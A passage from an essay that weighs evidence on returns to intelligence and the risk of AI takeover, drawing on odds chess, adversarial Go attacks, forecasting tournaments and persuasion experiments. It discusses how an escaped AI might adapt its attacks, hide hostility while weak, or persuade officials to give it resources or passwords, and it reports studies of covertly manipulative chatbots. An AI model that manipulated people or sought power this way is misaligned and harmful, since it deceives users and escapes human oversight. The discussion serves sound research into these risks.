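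With the same amount of search, the results in the middle column eventually fall while those in the right-hand column keep rising. A return curve drawn from the middle column alone would suggest that thinking more than a certain amount makes a player worse. So a measured return curve depends on the program's objective as well as its ability, and the first program someone tests may have the wrong objective.

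This also gives critics some support, because Stockfish did not detect that its opponent was an amateur and change its approach. People noticed the problem, trained new networks and rewrote the search. Defenders would say that a general intelligence, unlike a chess program, would adapt by itself. The chess results don't test that claim, though it is plausible, since human players adapt to weak opponents all the time.

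### What each side should have predicted

titotal's result was a limit on Stockfish. Experiments like this can only raise the known limit, because a win at some handicap proves that the handicap can be overcome, while a loss shows only that one program failed. A sceptic who wants a limit on all possible programs has to get it from the rules of the game. In chess a side with only a king can't give checkmate, so no program could ever win from there. Some smaller deficit must also be hopeless against a competent human, but the rules don't make it easy to say which.

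This lets defenders explain away every loss by saying that a better program would have won. In chess that turned out to be correct, but they could have said the same if odds programs had never improved. To make it a prediction, a defender in 2023 needed to name a handicap, an opponent, a speed and a date. For example, they could have predicted that by the end of 2025 some program playing without its queen would score 50% against international masters in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's estimates suggest that this would have been about right.

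A sceptic could have predicted that no program would break even with grandmasters at rook odds by the same date. The blitz results would have refuted this. The same prediction about slow games would still stand, because the estimated break-even rating of 2400 is 100 points below the usual standard for a grandmaster. Both sides could therefore have been right about chess, and they would have learned that thinking time matters about as much as the missing rook.

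The Effective Altruism Forum post did make a specific prediction. Nobody seems to have tested AlphaZero without a queen, but as a claim about superhuman programs in general, the prediction fails in blitz. If a player rated 2400 breaks even, one rated 2500 should score about 64%, which is too close to count as crushing the program. In slow games the prediction is probably right. The Jerusalem organisers guess that adults rated about 2000 would break even against a program missing two knights, and a missing queen is a larger handicap, so a 2500 player should score at least 95%.

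When Kaufman announced the next challenge, in which Leela would play blitz without its knights, he made the right kind of forecast by predicting that a player would probably need a rating above 2700 to win. People on either side of the argument about AI could make similar forecasts for slow games. A critic who thinks that returns level off could name the handicap at which the programs will stop improving against a given class of opponent. Leela Chess Zero's developers expect its odds programs to keep improving much faster than programs for ordinary chess, so it might not take long to test such a forecast.

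### Hidden information and alliances

In two-player games, hidden information hasn't protected human experts from programs for long. Critics might expect it to protect the weaker side because politicians and generals, unlike chess and Go players, can't see everything. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professional poker players over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players of Stratego, in which each player sees where the enemy's pieces are but not which pieces they are.

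Both programs aimed for an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can exploit, such as random play in rock-paper-scissors. They didn't rely on a model of their opponents' weaknesses. People make enough mistakes in these games to lose even to a player that doesn't try to exploit those mistakes. In odds chess, exploiting the opponent became essential because the unexploitable strategy was already losing.

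Poker also shows how luck can hide a large lead in ability. Libratus won about 0.15 big blinds per hand, the big blind being the larger of two forced bets. If the result of a single hand typically varies by 15 big blinds, then over 100 hands the expected profit is about 15 big blinds and the typical random variation is 15 × √100 = 150. The better player would then finish ahead only about 54% of the time. The expected profit would reach twice the random variation only after roughly 40,000 hands. A machine trying to take over the world might get only one attempt, so if such attempts depend as heavily on chance as a poker hand does, even a very able machine would be taking a big risk.

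Diplomacy comes closest to the claim about decisive advantage, because the players can combine against a leader. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then move at the same time. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, sending written messages to people who did not know it was a machine. Its average score was about 26%, more than double its opponents' average, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

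Cicero was clearly better than its opponents but got only about a quarter of the points, compared with an equal share of 14% for each of the seven players. That was far less than the other six got combined. However, Cicero's skill was within the human range, so the result is weak evidence about how a much more able player would do. A better test would pit a far stronger negotiator against six people who know which player is the machine. The result would then depend partly on whether they could form a stable alliance against it.

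### The blind spot in Go programs

For several years, Go programs seemed unbeatable by humans. Then Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

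The Elo formula gives an amateur practically no chance against KataGo, because it assumes that one number describes each player's strength against everybody. That assumption can fail when an opponent has found a specific weakness. Later versions of KataGo were trained against the attack, but researchers found new attacks that worked. Joshi suggests that search-contempt might produce more robust programs, because it steers training games towards positions that the network misjudges.

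Leela beats grandmasters from a lost position by finding what people overlook, and Pelrine beat KataGo in much the same way. So a side that is weaker overall can also win by exploiting a flaw, if it gets enough chances to look for one. Wang and Gleave's team could train for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. An AI company has a similar advantage over a model on its own servers. That advantage would be much smaller against a model that had escaped and could change its methods after each failed attack.

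### From the board to the world

Games clearly pass the test of a gap in ability wider than the human range. Odds games also make resources unequal, though only on a small scale. A side without its queen still has 77% of its opponent's material, while an AI that began with some computing power and a network connection would have a far smaller share of the world's resources. Hardly anyone on either side of the AI debate said in advance what they would conclude from the odds results. The remaining test is whether the domain is open-ended, and chess differs from the world on this in ways that don't all point in one direction.

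The fixed rules of chess mostly protect the weaker player. Stockfish can't invent a new piece, as an AI might invent a new technology, and an amateur knows every move Stockfish could legally make. Each player also knows what the other wants and that the game has begun. A commenter on titotal's post objects that a hostile AI would not announce itself when it was weakest, so discovering the conflict would itself be a contest of intelligence. Another commenter argues that an AI trained on most of the world's information starts with a large resource advantage.

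The rules of chess also protect the stronger player, because the human can't win by switching off the computer. titotal points out that an AI would at first depend on people for its electricity and hardware, and would find it difficult to use its intelligence to stop a missile heading for its servers.

Allies could help either side. A very persuasive AI might win over some of its opponents, and people who recognised a common threat might stop fighting one another. Speed could also favour either side. Chess players take turns, so a faster thinker gets no extra moves. But the 600-point difference between blitz and slow games shows how much worse people play when they have to hurry, and people defending against an AI in a fast-moving cyberattack would have to hurry too. If the AI's plan required a factory that took two years to build, its opponents would have time to think.

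The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that we can learn from the way superhuman programs play. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries, and grandmasters can follow most of its moves. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. The post predicts that a superintelligence designing a fusion power plant would start from known approaches and run experiments as people do, only more efficiently.

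Clancy replied in a comment on the post that chess may have too few possible strategies for radically new ideas to matter. Go has many more, so if AlphaGo Zero found more that humans had missed, that would suggest that intelligence becomes more powerful as a domain becomes more open. Another commenter proposed comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go in the same way. Some evidence supports the pattern. Perfect play at noughts and crosses gains nothing against a competent adult. In Go, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero discovered standard human sequences of corner moves and later preferred variations that nobody had known.

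But three closed games are a small basis for extrapolating to politics or war, and all of them give a learner fast, reliable feedback. Real conflicts offer many more strategies, which should favour the abler side, but they also make it much harder to learn which strategies work. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need contests with open-ended moves and results that take weeks or months to arrive.

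## AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments come closer to real politics than any board game. Organisers ask who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war, and everyone learns the answers weeks or months later. Forecasting is also one of the few tests that people on both sides of this dispute have named.

The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. Many outcomes are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster would make some errors. They call this irreducible error and think the best people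 are already close to that minimum. They based their prediction about persuasion on the same reasoning.

Scott Alexander accepted forecasting as a test in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but says he has never found a decisive refutation of their prediction. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, he thinks the human level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI keeps improving far beyond that level, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer after two.

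### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

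Irreducible error has an exact meaning here. Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q. The expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and one who says 80% expects 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second term is already close to zero for the best humans. Nobody can check this directly, because p is unobservable. But if one forecaster reliably scores lower than another on the same questions, part of the higher score was avoidable.

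The true chance also depends on what a forecaster can find out, so one who reads more can get below a limit that seemed fixed to others. An election that looks open a week before the vote may look settled to someone who has read the first local counts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel for another.

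Scores are informative only when the forecasters have answered the same questions. As Alexander points out, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. The US Senate elections of November 2026 show how much the questions matter. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events, and Good Judgment sells their work. With the Alaska race still undecided, the superforecasters would average 0.086 if the Democrat won it and 0.108 if the Republican did, compared with 0.101 and 0.130 for Polymarket. The superforecasters' scores were lower, and therefore better, either way, but that single race could change their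 score by at least as much as their lead over the market.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the best head-to-head comparison of people and AI. The AI entrants are bots, programs that use one or more language models to research a question and produce a probability. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

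According to Metaculus, the bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on questions the professionals did not answer. Using separate questions matters because the top ten of 173 entrants will include some that were merely lucky, and their luck shouldn't carry over to new questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

Metaculus compares teams using a logarithmic score instead of Brier scores. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

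| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest paper, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026), reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points. That lead is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be about 6 points in either direction. The spring result was more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

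Over the first four seasons, the bots didn't improve relative to the professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction during that period, and by the middle of 2025 an observer could have concluded that bots had levelled off well below the best people. Within a year the gap had almost closed. If the scores level off near zero in 2027, that plateau might also be temporary.

Individual professionals still do better than the bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of the ten did. The spring bots did worst on the kinds of question usually asked about elections. They scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones, compared with +3.47 on numeric ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Matching the professionals across all subjects doesn't show that bots match them in geopolitics, which is the subject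 of the prediction.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and one of Preseen's bots came third. On August 20, near the end of the summer Cup, a bot called Laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville calls these exhibition results, and luck plays a large part. When Alexander looked at the summer standings in early July, only two of the humans and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's third-place bot had fallen to 40th. The next Cup ends on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus 2026).

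### ForecastBench

The other major comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute added that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

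This comparison is indirect because the human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. To adjust for differences in difficulty, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score on every market question. Dominus (2026) recalculated the results in *The Copier Line*. On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173 (95% confidence interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055), and the two intervals largely overlap.

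Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams consistently do better than individuals. This is a strong objection if the benchmark is meant to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since they specified teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the AI systems caught up. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Many of those who expected an early date also said that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much, because the human forecasts were frozen and many questions rewarded access to data.

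Copying is a further problem, because ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the market's price. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close, and each passes the usual statistical threshold if tested alone. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. So copying is a reason to doubt most of the AI entries, but it doesn't explain how the best one matched people who saw the same prices.

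A Financial Times test, which Good Judgment summarises, compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices, and the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% at one point. These differences have little effect on Brier scores. When the event happens, a forecast of 88% scores 0.014 and a forecast of 100% scores 0. The 100% forecast would have scored 1 if the cut hadn't come.

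By November 19, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The summer Metaculus result supports "equal" but not yet "beat". The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which will at least replace the two-year-old forecasts.

### Money made on markets

Some striking reports of AI forecasting are about profits. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said that a company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes both, but the figures come from people with AI forecasts to sell, and founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to mention it.

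Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the AIs forecast better than the best humans. Alexander thinks top human superforecasters probably beat the stock market too. But a person may need hours to find one mispriced bet and can put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects, while an AI can look for such bets in hundreds of markets every week. Alexander summarized in July that bots might be very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better in everything else.

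A trader's gains also shrink as it buys, because its purchases raise the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens and costs 40 cents, and an AI correctly puts the chance at 50%. If every $1,000 it spends raises the price by 1 cent, the price reaches 50 cents after $10,000, and buying more has no expected profit. By then the AI holds about 22,300 contracts, worth about $11,160 on average, so its expected profit is about $1,160, and would be no higher if it had a million dollars to spend.

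Alexander asked the founder who had made $2 million whether the AI could do it again. The founder had multiplied the original stake by about 57,000, and repeating that would turn the $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. This is some evidence that better forecasts don't easily lead to a decisive advantage, at least through small markets where several capable bots compete.

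### Predicting which ventures will raise money

AI has done much better against people who aren't known to be good forecasters. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested 19 language models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so no model could have seen the results in its training data. They also deposited all the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

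Each model read anonymous summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more money. After 870 comparisons, the researchers ranked the projects by how often the model had chosen them. They gave the same task to 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and asked three investors with business-school training to rank all 30 projects without any technology. They measured how well each ranking matched the money raised, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing.

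The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor scored 0.45 and got 67% of pairs right, while the managers' combined ranking scored only 0.19. The model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three investors also favours the models, since the top score in a larger group includes more luck. Several models scored above 0.60, though, so the result doesn't depend on one model's luck.

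Experienced managers were therefore far from the irreducible error on this task. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained forecasters and geopolitics, and none of these people had an established record of accurate forecasts. The result shows that AI can outperform ordinary professionals at a messy business judgement, which puts it somewhere inside the human range.

### What parity and a plateau would show

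Matching the best human forecasters doesn't show whether AI can surpass them. Alexander expected AI to get this far, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows it, so parity is about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The evidence will start to favour one side only when the bots clearly outperform the professionals or fail to do so for a long time.

Even a long plateau could be caused by either noise in the world or a limit on how well current AI can think. Averaging forecasts can distinguish the two. If two forecasters have the same average Brier score but often disagree, the average of their probabilities scores better than either forecaster, by a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. If they typically differ by 20 percentage points, the improvement is 0.2²/4 = 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench.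 Forecasters who had both reached the irreducible error would give the same probabilities, so averaging would not improve their score. Metaculus has both teams' forecasts on the same questions and could check this now, though it would need several hundred questions, because one team might have matched the other by luck.

If the plateau turned out to come from noise, Alexander's wider inference would fail, because randomness in elections gives no reason to expect a plateau in research, where outcomes may depend much less on chance. The plateau would still matter to the argument about power, because success at forecasting would have stopped rising with ability, as it does in noughts and crosses. A machine planning a takeover would face the same unpredictable events as everyone else, though it might partly avoid the problem by choosing plans that work however those events turn out.

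A clear AI lead would be harder for sceptics to explain, but the wording of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still let them dispute the result. It compares AI with people who use "simple automated tools", and de Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If a language model counts as a simple tool, a human team can copy the AI's forecasts and never fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human flaws such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. Organisers could correct for poor calibration by applying a standard formula to the human forecasts before comparing them with the AI's.

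De Neufville's explanation of the bots' progress also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks. He says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. If he is right, speed makes forecasts more accurate even when nobody is in a hurry.

However, better forecasts don't necessarily bring power. The world's best human forecasters have little. A defender of the narrow-range reply would set that fact aside, but there is a reason for it that would also apply to machines. Someone who wants to change the world needs to know what will happen if they act in a certain way, and most tournament questions are only about what will happen. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier on conditional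 questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

The institute has a promising way to study forecasts of an action's effects. Its researchers use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A forecaster who predicted these effects well could use the forecasts to choose moves, so accuracy would lead to power much more directly, at least inside the game.

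AI forecasts can also be much cheaper than human ones. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, whereas a human team might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. If anyone can buy the best forecasts for a few dollars, a government and its opponents will both have them. A party would gain a lead only if it kept a much better forecaster to itself.

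### A score and a date

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they gave no date. Alexander didn't give a score either, but he expected a good idea of the answer by roughly July 2027 and a decisive one by roughly July 2028.

In July 2026, Alexander put the best bots at about 31 points on a Metaculus leaderboard and the professionals at 36, with bots gaining 0.9 points a month. On that trend, if the professionals' score stays the same, the bots should be about 6 points ahead in July 2027 and 17 points ahead in July 2028. The leaderboard uses a different scale from the team contests, and Alexander estimated the bots' 31 points by extrapolating from ready-made models and adding nine months of progress for specialised software.

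The team contests offer a cleaner test. The professional team led the bot team by 9 to 20 points in the first four seasons, and few people would have called that lead meaningless. By the same standard, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would fail if, by July 2028, the bot team led by at least 10 points on geopolitical questions in two consecutive seasons, with the whole 95% confidence interval above zero both times. The professionals would have to work as a team without language models.

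The prediction would hold up well if the bots' lead on those questions stayed below 5 points until July 2028 while AI kept improving quickly at other work. Six seasons as noisy as the summer of 2026 would have a combined margin of error under 3 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to hide a 10-point lead. A lead of 5 to 10 points would be inconclusive, and both sides could reasonably ask for more seasons.

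## AI against expert human persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor paired their prediction about forecasting with one about persuasion. Persuasion matters here because in many accounts of how an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, it gets its first resources by persuading people to provide them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that an AI could convince people to act for it before it could act in the world by itself. If the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anything can be, a superintelligence would get little further this way than a gifted demagogue.

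### The wording of the prediction

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". As with forecasting, the humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the self-interest condition critical. They discount some earlier tests, in which researchers only asked people whether they believed a claim or had an AI persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. They also say it isn't clear how much to allow for the "limited patience" of human persuaders.

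Researchers could test AI systems against teams of trained human persuaders by giving each participant £50 and offering to swap it for a ticket with a one-in-four chance of £100. The ticket is worth £25 on average, so most people should refuse. The AI systems and the human teams would each try to talk participants into swapping, and the researchers would compare how often each succeeded. The researchers could refund any losses afterwards.

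Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this. The closest is by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). They gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Compared with a neutral adviser, the manipulative ones shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones, and most people still called them helpful. But the participants were only rating options in imagined situations, and no human persuader tried the same task, so a skilled salesperson might have done just as well.

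### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human experts in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI without being told which, then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

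The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers also ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and hired the best.

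| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

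Defenders of the narrow-range reply can cite these results as support. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, a larger gap than the 3.6 points by which the debaters beat online workers recruited more or less at random. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no difference in persuasiveness among the elite debaters, so someone who had studied only them might have wrongly concluded that nobody could do much better.

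The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. These sums are very small compared with those in the firm's real campaigns for the charity, which had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each.

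Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted small gifts to charity more than a year before this result, so they can set it aside without making up a new reason. The AI was also trying to inform people, and getting someone to act against their own interests may require something different. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The prediction is still open, but the experiments weaken the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the best human persuaders were already near a limit set by irreducible error, but at changing opinions by text, those persuaders were at least four points short of that limit.

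### Whether the AI argued better or just wrote more

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

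The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Groups of humans and AI systems that made more claims changed opinions more. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The people they were trying to persuade were almost completely unable to tell when claims were false.

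The AI doesn't seem to have chosen better facts than the debaters did. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, to between four and five, yet they still tied with an AI that made 12. The first few claims may account for most of the persuasive effect, but these figures show no sign of a superhuman ability to pick the right argument.

Another experiment, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), complicates the explanation based on volume. An AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling it to be concise halved the number of words and cut the claims by a third, without detectably weakening the effect. Belief fell by an average of 13.8 points when the AI was told to be concise, but by only 3.8 points when it was told to avoid facts. These results and Hackenburg's can both be right. Hackenburg's results for the limited AI suggest that tripling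 the number of claims adds about 4 points, so removing a third of them should weaken the effect by only about 1.5 points. The estimate in *Just the Facts* was uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss that small.

Whether this advantage is a return to intelligence depends on whether speed counts as part of intelligence. Defenders can reasonably count it, since MIRI's answer to Davis relied on machines that think much faster than people. But the advantage from writing faster is limited by how fast the other person can read and reply. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a machine that wrote a thousand times faster would gain almost nothing.

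The experiment's rules also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and debaters couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows teams and simple automated tools, which should cover a file of prepared paragraphs. Since the AI lost its lead when it was slowed down, letting the humans work faster might also remove much of that lead.

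### Eight weeks of covert argument

The effect of AI persuasion can be far smaller outside a single attentive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

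*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In most experiments, researchers pay people to receive the message. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when its topic came up. Its average effect was about what we would see if fewer than one in ten users had had the open conversation and the rest had heard no argument.

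This is the critics' best evidence that persuasive skill alone brings little power. If a better model doubled the effect of every covert argument, opinion would move by 2 points instead of 1. Getting everyone to sit through an open conversation would add 20 points. Influence would then depend mostly on who can get people's attention, which fits Patel's view that power comes more from a person's position than from their intelligence.

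Defenders can answer that an AI seeking power might need to persuade only a few engineers or officials, not the public, and that it could choose people who already ask it for advice all day. An average shift of 1 point among thousands of users could include large shifts in a few of them. The advisers in Sabour and Liu's experiment match this situation more closely than a chatbot that tries to persuade users only when they mention economic policy.

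Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading would be a serious problem for an AI that needed lasting political support, but not for one that needed someone to hand over a password once.

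Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in the real world as it does in studies, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. This counts somewhat against large returns to intelligence, but rival campaigns can use the same models, so their efforts may partly cancel out.

People can also defend themselves against AI persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI also helps. Hackenburg's participants had no such warning and no AI of their own to check what they were told, but in a real conflict, many of the people an AI tried to persuade would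 have both.

### How to test whether persuasion keeps improving

Some evidence already suggests that more powerful models persuade better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people each talked with one of 19 models. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling an effect of 13 points would take about eight tenfold increases, or roughly a hundred million times as much computing power.

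This is weak evidence for continuation. The 19 models included small ones that were probably much worse than a skilled human, and larger models may simply have supplied more facts. Computing power is also a poor measure of ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, so developers' choices may matter as well as scale.

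A dose-response experiment would be a better test. In medicine, researchers use these to measure how a drug's effect changes with the dose. Here the dose would be ability, measured by something unrelated to persuasion, such as METR's time horizon. Researchers could test six models, the weakest of which ties with coached debaters when limited to human length and speed, so that the other five are all beyond the human range. Models released four months apart would differ by about one doubling of the time horizon.

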